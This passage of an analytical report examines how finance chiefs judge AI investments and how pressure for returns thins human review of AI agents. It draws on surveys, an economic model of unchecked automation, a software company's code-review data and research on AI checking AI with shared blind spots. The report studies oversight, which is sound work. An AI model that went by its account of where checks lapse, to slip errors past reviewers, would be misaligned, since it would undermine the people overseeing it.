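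Lin, Pervan and McDermid's *A Survey of IS/IT Investment Evaluation Practices in Australia* reports the results of a British survey that Ballantine and Stray published in 1998. In the British survey, 72% of companies used cost-benefit analysis to appraise projects, 60% used payback, 43% used ROI and 24% used net present value. These figures don't measure how much weight companies gave to soft benefits, which a cost-benefit analysis can include.

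In 1999, Lin and colleagues sent the IT chiefs of Australia's 500 largest organizations a survey that asked about intangible benefits. Of those who answered, 84.7% said they included such benefits when they appraised IT projects, which is evidence that companies don't simply ignore what they can't count. But the IT chiefs named cost savings as the most important benefit to consider in planning. Among those who included intangible benefits, only about a third often or always reviewed them later. Few companies would therefore have learned whether the intangible benefits they expected were real, which gives a finance chief little reason to trust the next estimates.

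Only 69 of the 500 IT chiefs replied, and those with an orderly process may have been more willing to answer. IT managers also usually wrote the justification themselves. A finance chief at the same company might have said that the intangible benefits were in the document but had no effect on the decision.

Some companies put figures on intangible benefits. *Evaluation of information technology investment* (Anandarajan and Wen, 1999) presents a case study in which discussions with staff from every affected department produced values for these benefits and for costs that would otherwise have stayed hidden. For an AI agent, such discussions would include the legal and customer service departments, which might have to deal with its mistakes.

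Ward, Daniel and Peppard (2008), in *Building Better Business Cases for IT Investments*, recommend finding a measure for every benefit, even those that people can judge only by opinion. In a 2007 draft of the article, Ward and colleagues give an example based on a mobile phone company that planned to upgrade its call center. The company expected better service to stop 1,750 customers a year from leaving, avoiding a loss of £500 on each. The total, £875,000, was almost half of the £1.8 million in yearly financial benefits. The business case also listed benefits, such as more motivated staff, without putting a monetary value on them.

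Avoiding a loss can therefore be enough to justify an investment, and this could be true of human review too. The phone company could estimate its loss because customers left often and it counted them. An insurer could likewise estimate its losses from everyday errors in claims, but not from rare catastrophes.

### When it makes sense to discount soft benefits

Finance departments have good reason to be skeptical of claimed benefits, because accepting every claim in full would lead them to approve projects that lose money. Ward and colleagues also surveyed more than 100 European organizations. A business case was compulsory at 96% of them, but 69% said they did not adequately quantify the benefits, and 38% said their approach led them to overstate benefits frequently to get funding. In Lin and colleagues' Australian survey, 26.2% admitted that their process overstated benefits to win approval.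 The true shares could be higher, because people may be reluctant to admit this.

The right discount probably differs from one company to another, because some overstate benefits more often than others. Ward and colleagues called an organization more successful if over half of its IT projects delivered the expected benefits and senior managers were satisfied with the value they got from IT. Only 20% of the more successful organizations said that they often overstated benefits, compared with over half of the less successful ones. This doesn't show that honest business cases make projects succeed, because exaggeration raises the expectations that a project has to meet.

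A discount can also reward the exaggeration it is meant to correct. In the claims office, finance counts a fifth of the tool's $1.2m time saving, or $0.24m, and rejects the tool because it costs $0.3m. A manager who claimed a saving of $1.8m for the same tool would get credit for $0.36m and win approval. Once managers learn this, they will all inflate their claims, and finance will have reason to apply a larger discount.

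Checking results after the purchase would be fairer. Howell and Soucy argued that people who expect an audit won't inflate their estimates. Yet fewer than half of the organizations in Ward and colleagues' survey formally assessed the value their IT projects had delivered. *Achieving strategic benefits from business IT projects*, another survey, found that companies make much less use of the business case once they have approved a project.

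The case for discounting soft benefits is much weaker when applied to the cost of errors. A manager who wants approval for an AI agent has reason to exaggerate the time it will save and play down the mistakes it will make. A skeptical finance chief should therefore lower the estimate of time saved and raise the estimate of losses from errors. Leaving those losses out of the business case treats them as zero, which is the assumption most favorable to the manager's proposal.

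Ward and colleagues write that a purely financial focus can also lead companies to leave out functions that don't seem immediately essential, and to understate what they will spend on training and redesigning work. Companies could easily leave out human review in this way, since an agent can run without it. But the head of a review team may exaggerate the losses the team prevents, so finance also needs to ask who produced the estimate.

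None of these researchers asked people to choose between an assistive AI tool and an autonomous agent, or to decide how many reviewers to keep. Their work gives good reason to think that people can give too much weight to a numeric benefit, but applying it to AI purchases is an inference. To test this more directly, a researcher could give finance staff the same proposal for an AI agent and include a figure for expected error losses in a randomly chosen half of the copies. If the staff who saw the figure approved more money for human review, that would show that leaving it out reduces funding for review.

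## What finance chiefs ask of AI projects

A committee's preference for countable benefits matters only if finance has a large say in AI projects. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, executives reported who decides on AI spending, what returns they want and how much autonomy they would give an agent. Most of these surveys come from consultancies and research firms that sell advice on AI, and the executives' answers may not match what their companies do.

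### Who has the final say

The answer depends on who is surveyed. Deloitte asked finance leaders in its *Finance Trends* survey which responsibilities they lead outside the traditional scope of finance. For *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), BCG asked chief executives about their "level of involvement in decision making related to AI." Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026) draws on interviews with the people in charge of companies' AI strategies.

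| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, spring 2026 | 1,434 finance leaders, 62% of them one level below the CFO | 54% lead the allocation of AI and technology capital across the company |
| BCG, published January 2026 | 640 CEOs | 72% call themselves the main decision maker on AI |
| Verdantix, published August 2026 | 306 leaders responsible for AI strategy | The CEO makes the final decision on major AI investments at 40% of organizations, and the chief information officer or head of IT at 23% |

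Futurum, another research firm, puts 72% of AI purchasing decisions in the hands of technical executives and only 11% in those of the CEO.

These results are easier to reconcile if leading budget allocation differs from making the final decision. A finance chief may set the size of the AI budget and the format of the business case, while the CEO picks the projects. Verdantix lists CFOs among the key influencers. People may also overstate their own role, which would help explain why 72% of CEOs say they are the main decision maker but AI strategists name the CEO at only 40% of organizations.

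In May and June 2026, the consultancy Pearl Meyer surveyed 116 board members, CEOs, other top executives and senior managers (Gerut, 2026, *Companies are spending trillions on AI*). Only 34% of the top executives below the CEO said it was consistently clear which executive or team makes decisions about AI, compared with 57% of the senior managers. The groups were small, but these top executives are the people most likely to be putting the systems in place.

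Constellation Research's *CFOs taking on more AI oversight, says Deloitte* (2026) suggests that CEOs often led on AI at the start of 2026 and that overspending shifted control to CFOs later that year. That may be right, but comparing the BCG and Deloitte surveys can't establish it, because BCG asked CEOs and Deloitte asked finance leaders.

More CFOs expect finance to take a larger role in business cases than in AI initiatives. For *The CFO Agenda 2026* (2026), the New York Stock Exchange and Oliver Wyman Forum, the consultancy's research arm, surveyed 494 CFOs and asked how finance would increase its role in company-wide performance over the next three years. Respondents could choose up to three answers. Business cases and capital allocation that span several departments were chosen by 64%, and company-wide AI initiatives by 38%.

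How a project is judged may matter more than who approves it. When Deloitte asked how companies most often approve large AI and technology investments, 25% of finance leaders described a formal process that requires a quantified ROI and a business case. Another 27% rely mainly on stage gates, in which a pilot gets a little money and receives more if it meets its goals. Those goals could be financial, or they could concern accuracy or the number of users. The formal ROI process is the main route to approval about as often as a direct order from executives or the board.

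Failure to earn a return doesn't usually end the spending either. When BCG asked 2,360 executives what they would do if their AI investments did not produce "the desired financial impact in the next 12 months," only 6% said they planned to pull back. The option of staying the course also included making strategic changes, so a company that chose it could keep its AI budget the same and move money from an assistive tool to an agent. Half of the CEOs told BCG that their job stability depended on getting AI right by 2026, which gives them a personal reason to want a visible result.

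### Slower hiring and more software

In October 2025, more than 300 CFOs and other finance leaders told Gartner about their budgets for the next year. According to Gartner (2026), they expected headcount to grow by 2% in 2026, down from 6% in 2025. Three-quarters planned to raise technology budgets, and 48% planned to raise them by at least 10%.

These finance leaders still expected to employ more people, so their budgets show slower hiring rather than net job cuts. The budgets don't show that companies moved money from hiring to AI, because a company that expects weak sales may hire less anyway. In *CFOs Slash Hiring to Fund AI*, Noto (2026) quotes Alok Ajmera, chief executive of the finance software company Prophix, as saying that finance chiefs at four out of five mid-sized companies were freezing or reducing the capacity of their teams. Ajmera distinguishes hiring more slowly from letting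 people go.

*Working with AI* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, reports similar findings from 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model, Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles. Anthropic sells Claude and interviewed only its own customers, who may be more enthusiastic than other companies.

If companies save mainly by hiring less, finance chiefs have less reason to prefer agents, because an assistive tool can also let a department leave vacancies open. Agents have a clearer advantage when a company wants to remove whole jobs at once.

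Slower hiring could still reduce the amount of human review each item gets. If a department doubles the work its agents produce and hires nobody, the same employees checking for the same number of hours would have half as long for each item. The budget would not show this reduction, and the company would not have dismissed any reviewers.

### What finance counts as a gain

Finance departments put more of their own AI effort into productivity than into better decisions. Gartner's *45% of CFOs Say Their AI Investments Lean Toward Productivity* (2026), based on a March 2026 survey of 204 finance leaders, puts the share leaning toward decision quality at 20%. The announcement is inconsistent about whether these figures are shares of CFOs or shares of investments. Either way, they cover AI inside finance and don't show what finance approves for a claims office or a call center.

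When Deloitte asked finance leaders more broadly how they evaluate AI investments, 36% named time and productivity metrics as key and 23% named revenue. Tim Deacon, the CFO of the insurer Sun Life, told Deloitte that cost efficiencies are "a lot clearer" than the revenue AI might bring. This fits the idea that finance chiefs give more weight to benefits they can measure.

A productivity project doesn't have to remove jobs or use AI that acts on its own. Gartner (2025) asked finance departments that had adopted AI what they used it for. The most common use was knowledge management, which helps people find and organize information (49%), followed by accounts payable automation (37%) and error and anomaly detection (34%). Knowledge management normally assists a person, and error and anomaly detection can make other work easier to oversee.

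According to CFO Dive, Gartner found that only 17% of CFOs got significant or transformational value from AI projects aimed at productivity, compared with 31% for projects aimed at decision quality. This could persuade finance chiefs to move money toward tools that help people make decisions. But some of the gap may exist only because claims of better decisions are hard to disprove.

### Job cuts and returns

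Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 business executives in the third quarter of 2025, all at organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue that were piloting or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technology. About 80% reported workforce reductions, the figure that best fits the idea that autonomous systems replace people.

AI may have caused reductions at fewer than 80% of companies, because the sample left out companies without the technology and many large companies cut jobs somewhere for other reasons. The 80% figure is also compatible with the fact that only 23% of business-function leaders told Gartner in 2026 that AI had reduced headcount. A company may have cut jobs in one division while AI removed none in most of its departments.

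Gartner also found that organizations with modest or negative returns from autonomous technology were almost as likely to have cut staff as those with higher returns. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, concludes that workforce reductions "may create budget room, but they do not create return."

In this sample, knowing whether a company had cut jobs would not have helped much in guessing its return, but the correlation doesn't establish that job cuts have no effect. Suppose cutting jobs raises a company's ROI by five percentage points, but companies with falling sales earn five points less for reasons unrelated to AI and are more likely to cut jobs. The two effects could cancel out, and the survey would then find no difference.

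A yes-or-no question about cuts also puts a company that dismissed 1% of its staff in the same category as one that dismissed 20%. Poitevin told Angelo (2026), in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, that the layoffs looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts." Cuts that small might not change a company's return enough for executives to notice. Timing also matters, because a company pays severance before it saves on wages. And if 80% of 350 organizations made cuts, only about 70 did not, which is a small comparison group.

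Gartner's explanation is that companies do better when they invest in skills, roles and ways of working that let people guide autonomous systems. If so, paying for people who can oversee an agent may help it earn a return. But the causation could also run the other way, since a company with good returns has more money to spend on training.

Even a perfect measurement of returns would not show what finance prefers, because a committee can approve an agent for the salaries it is expected to save, and those savings may never arrive. Poitevin says many CEOs turn to layoffs "to demonstrate quick AI returns." If so, job cuts appeal to executives whether or not they pay off. In March 2025, Gartner (2025) advised CFOs to lower their expectations of AI's effect on productivity and headcount, and it was still warning them about headcount in November 2026. The repeated warning suggests that CFOs still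 expected cuts.

### Speed, margins and growth

Other surveys suggest that finance chiefs value several things besides a smaller payroll. The consultancy Bain asked CFOs in 2026 about their biggest win from AI. The most common answer was speed and shorter cycle times, at 48%, compared with 34% for headcount or cost savings.

Only 102 CFOs took part, so the 14-point gap could be due to chance. If the sample was random and each CFO gave one answer, the gap's 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +31 points. The CFOs also reported results rather than their reasons for approval. A CFO who bought software to cut jobs but kept the staff and got faster monthly accounts would have answered "speed."

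Pressure for speed can threaten human review more than pressure to cut costs does. Suppose an agent settles a claim in two minutes, but the claim then waits a day for a ten-minute human review. Dropping the review saves only ten minutes of pay, but it shortens the process from a day to two minutes. Bain wants companies to track measures such as days to close the accounts as rigorously as headcount and expense. It also advises them to map approvals and simplify decision rights before agents act by themselves. Managers who follow that advice may remove useful sign-offs along with pointless ones.

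*What Happens When CFOs Get Serious About Gen AI* (2026), from the business publisher PYMNTS, reports a December 2025 survey of 60 CFOs at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. The CFOs most often measured the ROI of generative AI by improvements in customer experience and profit margins, and they used headcount reduction less often than before. But a company that earns the same revenue with fewer employees improves its margin, so some of these CFOs may have counted the savings from job cuts as margin improvements.

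The Oliver Wyman Forum asked 179 CFOs who had made technology and AI a priority whether they saw it as "a cost/efficiency lever or growth lever." Only 17% saw it primarily as a way to grow. The survey's headline figure, that 76% use technology and AI as a growth lever, appears to include those who saw an equal mix of growth and savings, which would leave about 24% who thought mainly of cost. Most of these CFOs therefore seem to see AI as a way to both grow and save money.

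The pressure for quick savings probably varies with the kind of company. In the same survey, 40% to 42% of CFOs at small and midsize companies put payback period and cash flow among the top factors in allocating capital, compared with 14% at the largest companies. At private companies, 52% of CFOs did so, compared with 24% at public ones. Midsize companies also often lack a chief risk officer, so demand for a fast return may be strongest at companies with few specialists to question an agent's risks.

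The most direct evidence that executives associate returns with agents is a BCG survey of CEOs, in which about 90% agreed that "AI agents will finally enable my organization to see measurable ROI" in 2026. On average, the surveyed CEOs planned to spend over 30% of their AI investment on agents. The wording invites agreement, though, and the results don't include a matching statement about assistive tools. CEOs may also expect agents to pay off by raising sales, so their optimism doesn't show that they want to replace staff.

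### Boards and investors

Finance chiefs may ask for job cuts because someone above them wants to see savings. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 625 CEOs and board members, asked CEOs whether their board "overestimates what AI can replace," and more than a third agreed. Gartner, by contrast, says boards emphasize growth, better decisions and competitive advantage more than finance departments do. A board could mainly want growth and still think the company could achieve it with far fewer people.

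If share prices rose when companies blamed AI for layoffs, executives would have another reason to prefer cuts to less visible benefits. Researchers can test this with an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return the wider market would predict:

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

AR is the abnormal return, R is the share's actual return and Rₘ is the market's. α and β describe the share's usual relationship to the market, and researchers estimate them from earlier data. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises 1%, they would expect the share to rise 1.2%. If the share actually rises 3%, its abnormal return is 1.8%.

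Such a number would be hard to interpret even if it were reliably positive. Companies often announce layoffs together with earnings or new spending plans, so investors may be reacting to those. Layoffs attributed to AI can also have different motives. Angelo writes that Microsoft and Meta have said they needed to reduce headcount to free cash for AI infrastructure, so they were cutting jobs to pay for AI rather than because AI was doing the work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that some companies engage in "AI washing" by blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

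Angelo also reports that employers had attributed 49,135 layoffs to AI by the spring of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. This is weak evidence that the stock market rewards companies for replacing people, because the count records the reason employers gave, not how investors responded or whether an agent took over the work.

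### Delegation and collaboration in practice

AI usage records avoid some of the problems of asking executives. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks the use of Claude and distinguishes augmentation, in which a person collaborates with the model, from automation, in which the person delegates a task to it. If pressure for returns strongly pushed companies toward delegation, one might expect the automated share to grow.

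Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation was slightly more common in the week of February 5 to 12, 2026, than in its previous report, which covered November 2025. The increase appeared both in the Claude app and in traffic through the API, which lets other software call the model. The API figure is more relevant to a company's choice of system, because an insurer building a claims agent, for example, would typically use the API. The tasks people brought to the app had also become more varied, and a change in the mix of tasks could raise the augmented share even if people handled each task as before.

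The June 2026 edition breaks usage down more finely, separating ordinary chats from API use and from sessions in Cowork, another Anthropic product (Anthropic, 2026). This helps because how people use a chatbot is weak evidence of how much freedom a company gives an agent that runs inside its own software.

These categories also do not measure human oversight. Anthropic (2026) measures features such as Claude's autonomy by asking Claude questions about anonymized transcripts. A transcript can show that someone delegated a report, but not whether three colleagues read it before it went out. A person may also exchange ten messages with the model and then paste the answer into a ledger without checking it. The data comes from one developer's customers, many of whom never had to submit a business case.

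BCG and the journal *MIT Sloan Management Review* surveyed 2,102 people in 2025 about AI in their organizations. BCG reports that 10% said AI systems already had decision-making authority to a large extent, and 35% expected this in three years. That forecast may be too high, since executives often overestimate how fast a technology will spread.

### Finance as a restraint on agents

Finance departments also have reasons to limit AI systems' autonomy. They usually run the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in payments and financial reports. Under one of these controls, separation of duties, the employee who adds a supplier may not also pay it, so paying a fake supplier would take two dishonest people. An AI agent that adds suppliers, matches invoices and makes payments would combine duties that this control is meant to separate.

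A company could divide the work of paying invoices among several agents with separate permissions, but if they all run on the same model, one misleading invoice might fool them all. Requiring a person to approve payments avoids that problem and gives auditors, who test whether controls worked, someone who can explain the decision. A finance chief who has to answer for a missing payment may therefore want more human review than the manager who requested the agents does.

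Insurance-Canada.ca's *Trust Emerges as Main Barrier to Agentic AI Adoption in Finance* (2025) reports a Deloitte poll of finance staff in which 59.7% trusted AI agents to make decisions only within a defined framework, with people making the judgment calls. Just 2.7% trusted agents with judgment calls as well, and 19.9% did not trust them with any decisions.

CFOs were even more cautious about giving agents access to money and data. PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications* describes a September 2025 report on US companies in which no CFO would give agents unrestricted access to company data and permission to carry out transactions. Only 8.3% would allow even moderate autonomy. Most wanted agents to prepare analyses and people to approve anything that moved money or created regulatory risk.

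By spring 2026, 77% of the finance leaders in Deloitte's survey said they were comfortable with agents going beyond recommendations to some form of autonomous decision-making. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 8% acceptance from a few months earlier, because "some form" could include letting an agent sort emails, and Deloitte surveyed people in 26 countries, most of them below the rank of CFO. Only 14% were comfortable with fully autonomous agents for more critical decisions. Constellation Research reports that 55% of the respondents needed some human oversight before they would be comfortable with agents in finance.

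Finance chiefs seem most careful where one mistake could be expensive. The Oliver Wyman Forum found that they were least interested in using AI for cash flow, working capital and treasury work because they feared high-impact errors. Ajmera, the Prophix chief, says that CFOs are comfortable with AI that writes reports and commentary but "extraordinarily uncomfortable" letting it touch journal entries, the individual records that make up a company's accounts. They appear to judge systems by what could go wrong rather than preferring tools to agents in general.

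This caution may not last. In Deloitte's survey, 42% of finance leaders said they wanted to do more with agents than they currently could, but needed stronger controls first. In PYMNTS's surveys, the share of CFOs who cited errors and output problems as a drawback of generative AI fell from 80% in July 2025 to 35% in December. The systems may have improved, the CFOs may have learned where to use them, or their staff may have been checking less and finding fewer mistakes.

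Finance's existing controls may also be too slow for agents. Gutierrez (2026), in *AI Agents Are Spending. Are CFOs in Control?*, warns that agents make spending decisions in real time and that financial controls are having trouble keeping up. According to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organizations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that exceeded approved cost limits. They might act faster if an agent were dangerous. But if a company learns from a monthly bill that an agent is out of control, the agent may already have repeated the same mistake thousands of times.

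### Agents outside the finance department

A CFO who refuses to let an AI agent post journal entries could still approve one that rejects insurance claims. But some evidence suggests that finance chiefs' caution extends beyond their own department. In Deloitte's survey, 48% of finance leaders said they lead work on AI trust, which includes making sure that AI outputs are reliable, accurate and explainable. They listed this among their responsibilities beyond traditional finance, so at least some of them presumably examine other departments' systems.

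However, finance leaders may mean something narrower by "governance" than a claims reviewer does. Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026) lists cost uncertainty, transparency and managing risks as CFOs' greatest concerns. A finance chief could address cost uncertainty by capping an AI agent's monthly bill, but the cap would not make the agent's decisions more accurate.

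CEOs can be cautious too. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that 60% of CEOs in BCG's survey had slowed the introduction of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. Yet almost all of those surveyed expected agents to produce a measurable return that year. Slowing down doesn't necessarily mean that a company used the time to hire reviewers.

Executives also differ on how much they expect AI to decide on its own. Angelo describes another Gartner survey of CEOs and other executives, in which about a third expected autonomous AI to help people make decisions but not to make them independently. Another 27% expected it to decide with little or no human involvement. If executives in the second group propose agents and finance examines only the cost, finance's own reluctance to use agents will not limit their adoption.

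None of these surveys asked the same finance chiefs to compare an agent in their own department with one elsewhere. They may well view the two differently, because finance has to recover the money and explain the failure to the auditors when its own agent pays the wrong supplier, while the customer and other departments deal with the consequences when a claims agent rejects a valid claim.

Even with strict financial controls, an insurer could also notice that its claims agent pays too much long before it would notice one that pays too little. When the agent pays a fraudulent claim, money leaves the company and an auditor can trace it. A wrongly rejected claim produces no payment and the ledger still balances, so the auditor may have no reason to look unless such errors become numerous enough to change what the insurer expects to owe.

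## What it costs to have people check AI work

If AI keeps getting cheaper and skilled labor doesn't, human checking will make up a growing share of the cost of using an agent, and companies under pressure to save money will want to cut back on checking.

### A model of what people can afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which AI can do more work than people can afford to check. They place all tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, with the tasks that are hardest to automate at the top. In the simplest version of the model, employers automate task i if

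i / K < w

The left side is the cost of having AI do the task. K is the computing power and reusable knowledge available to AI systems, so a higher K makes every task cheaper to automate. The wage, w, is what the employer would otherwise pay a person.

People can afford to check the result if

w · t / S < B

The left side is the cost of checking, including the checker's wage. The feedback time, t, is how long an error takes to show, which can be milliseconds for a bug that stops a program from running or years for a bad investment. S is the stock of human experience, which lowers the cost because an expert can often spot a bad result before it causes trouble. B is the most the employer will pay for checking.

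Suppose w = 1, B = 0.5 and t = i, so that errors take longer to show in tasks that are harder to automate.

| | Tasks employers automate | Tasks people can afford to check | Automated but unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0.4, S = 1 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.5 | 0 |
| K = 0.8, S = 1 | Below 0.8 | Below 0.5 | 0.3 |
| K = 0.8, S = 0.8 | Below 0.8 | Below 0.4 | 0.4 |

At K = 0.4, people can afford to check everything that employers automate. Doubling K extends automation to tasks below 0.8, but the limit on checking stays at 0.5, so 30% of all tasks are automated but not checked. If human experience then falls to 0.8, checking becomes more expensive and its limit drops to 0.4. The unchecked share rises to 40% of all tasks, or half of those that employers have automated.

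Higher wages can have a similar effect even if AI doesn't improve. With K at 0.4 and S at 1, raising the wage from 1 to 1.25 leads employers to automate tasks up to 0.5, while people can afford to check only those below 0.4. Hiring more experienced checkers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a checker with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more.

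### Why human review may not last

Catalini and colleagues think that keeping a human in the loop is unstable because automation removes the routine work from which junior staff learn. They call this the missing junior loop. In the model, experience changes over time according to

dS/dt = Tₘ + Tₛ − δS

Experience eventually settles at (Tₘ + Tₛ)/δ, where Tₘ is the time people spend on routine work, Tₛ is the time they spend practicing in simulations, and δ is the rate at which experience disappears, for example through retirement.

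Suppose that 10% of all experience disappears each year, people spend 10% of their time on routine work, and nobody practices in simulations. Experience then settles at 1. If automation reduces routine work to 8% of people's time, experience falls toward 0.8, the level in the last row of the table, and gets halfway there in about seven years. Spending 2% of people's time on simulated practice would prevent the decline. But a company would pay for that practice now and see the benefit years later, perhaps after the people it trained had left for a competitor.

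This equation leaves out what people learn by checking AI work. A junior who reviews an agent's work alongside an expert may learn much of what routine work used to teach. If so, experience would fall less than the model implies. Catalini and colleagues cite research that found declining demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. This decline fits their account, but the shortage of experts they predict would take years to appear.

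They also argue that experts speed up their own replacement. Each time an expert corrects an agent, the correction can become training data, which raises K and lets employers automate more tasks.

### When AI checks AI

An employer could have another AI system do the checking. In the model, this gets cheaper as computing power grows, until it costs less than having a person check. Catalini and colleagues warn that checking AI with AI can create false confidence, because an agent and its checker may make the same mistakes.

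Suppose an agent processes 10,000 invoices and gets 100 of them wrong. A checker that catches 90% of errors leaves 10. Now suppose half of the errors come from one supplier's unusual invoice format, and the checker, which runs on the same model as the agent, misreads the format in the same way. It catches 45 of the other 50 errors and leaves 55. If the company tested the checker only on other kinds of errors, the company would still believe it catches 90%.

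Catalini and colleagues represent this problem with a penalty, which they assume is much greater than one but don't measure. People can share blind spots too. Two clerks trained by the same manager may both misread the same invoice, so a company should ask how much the errors overlap in each case rather than assume that a human check is independent.

### What the model leaves out

The model's rule for automating a task leaves out the cost of errors. In the simplest version, an employer would automate a task to save €10 in wages even if the agent's mistakes cost €50. A careful company would leave that task to a person, so the model can overstate how much unchecked work companies will accept. The unchecked share also includes tasks whose errors cost too little to justify checking. The model's condition for checking leaves out the losses that review prevents, which the break-even rule in the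 claims-office example includes.

The result also depends on B staying fixed. If employers raised B from 0.5 to 0.8 when K doubled, people could check every automated task. In an extension of the model, Catalini and colleagues let the company choose B by weighing the cost of checking against what it would have to pay for unchecked failures. The checking budget then rises with the number of agents and with the company's liability. They only sketch this extension, but it is the version most relevant to pressure for ROI. A finance department that leaves error losses out of the business case behaves as if the company had no liability, which in the model reduces the checking budget to its minimum.

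In the model, checking is also expensive whenever errors take a long time to appear. But a lawyer can read a contract in an hour even if a dispute over it wouldn't arise for years. Catalini and colleagues reply that whoever approves the work remains responsible for it throughout those years. This is truer of an insurer than of a salaried clerk.

Workers, rather than employers, sometimes decide how much checking gets done. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents another theoretical model, in which a worker decides whether to give a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. Checking takes effort, and the worker has to redo the task after finding an error. Small changes in the ability of the worker or the AI can therefore make the worker switch suddenly from checking to not checking.

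A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a worker needs an hour to do a task by hand, or five minutes to give it to an AI and another 15 to check the result, and that checking catches every error. Suppose also that an error that gets through is as bad for the worker as 200 minutes of extra work.

- If the AI is wrong 11% of the time, delegating with a check costs the worker an average of 26.6 minutes, and delegating without one costs 27. The worker checks, and no errors get through.
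- If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the averages are 26 minutes with a check and 25 without. The worker stops checking, and 10% of the results are wrong.

The AI has improved slightly, but the company now gets many more wrong results. Its manager may not notice, because the business case can stay the same when the worker's behavior changes.

### A software company that doubled its output

Software companies are a good place to measure review because their systems record who proposed each change to the code, who reviewed it and whether anyone later undid it. A developer normally submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on and approve before someone merges it into the product.

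*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers estimate that developers' own use of AI raised their output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from AI.

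The number of people reviewing code grew much less than the amount of code:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share of pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Assuming the starting percentages applied in early 2025, human reviews more than doubled by April 2026, while unreviewed changes increased ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. By April 2026 there were 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and left 99 unreviewed. A manager who looked only at how busy the reviewers were would have missed the increase in unreviewed changes. In both periods, about half of all pull requests got a human approval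 without a comment, and some of those reviewers may not have looked closely.

Even so, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. Reverts per developer rose, but by less than the number of pull requests. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to fix bugs soon after merging code written by AI. In the two weeks after merging, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

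These measures would probably have picked up a sudden collapse in quality. They can miss security flaws, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain, and He and colleagues say they cannot rule out these problems. Less review could also make reverts rarer, because developers can't undo mistakes that nobody has found.

Reviewing code was expensive compared with having AI write it. In April 2026, the average developer used $856 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, or about $19 per pull request. If a reviewer cost the company $100 an hour, for example, about 12 minutes of review would cost as much. Review also caused delays. Before output rose sharply, nine in ten pull requests with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up mainly by sending fewer changes through this kind of review.

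Review became thinner for everyone because there was too much code, not because the company singled out AI's code for less scrutiny. After accounting for the author, the month and the size of the change, He and colleagues found that pull requests labeled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments.

The target was a count of merged changes rather than a financial return, and the company did not limit developers' spending on AI. The study therefore shows that human review can decline when a company pushes to increase something it counts, but not that an ROI requirement has this effect. It also covers only one company, and the change in review reached all of its developers at about the same time, so He and colleagues had no comparable group whose review stayed the same.

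The evidence from public code is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organizations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for those written with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so much of it may come from a few very active people. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, but they already had less review than other developers before agents were in use.

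### The case for less review

If reverts are a fair measure of quality, the reviews the software company dropped prevented few errors. A company that kept them would have paid skilled engineers to approve code that was already good enough, and customers would have waited longer for it. There is also evidence that adding a person can make results worse.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination did better than either one alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations.

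Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the difference. They used the same design, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel task, an employer that cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the AI alone.

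Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis of generative AI, has a similar overall result. It covers 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers call this finding exploratory.

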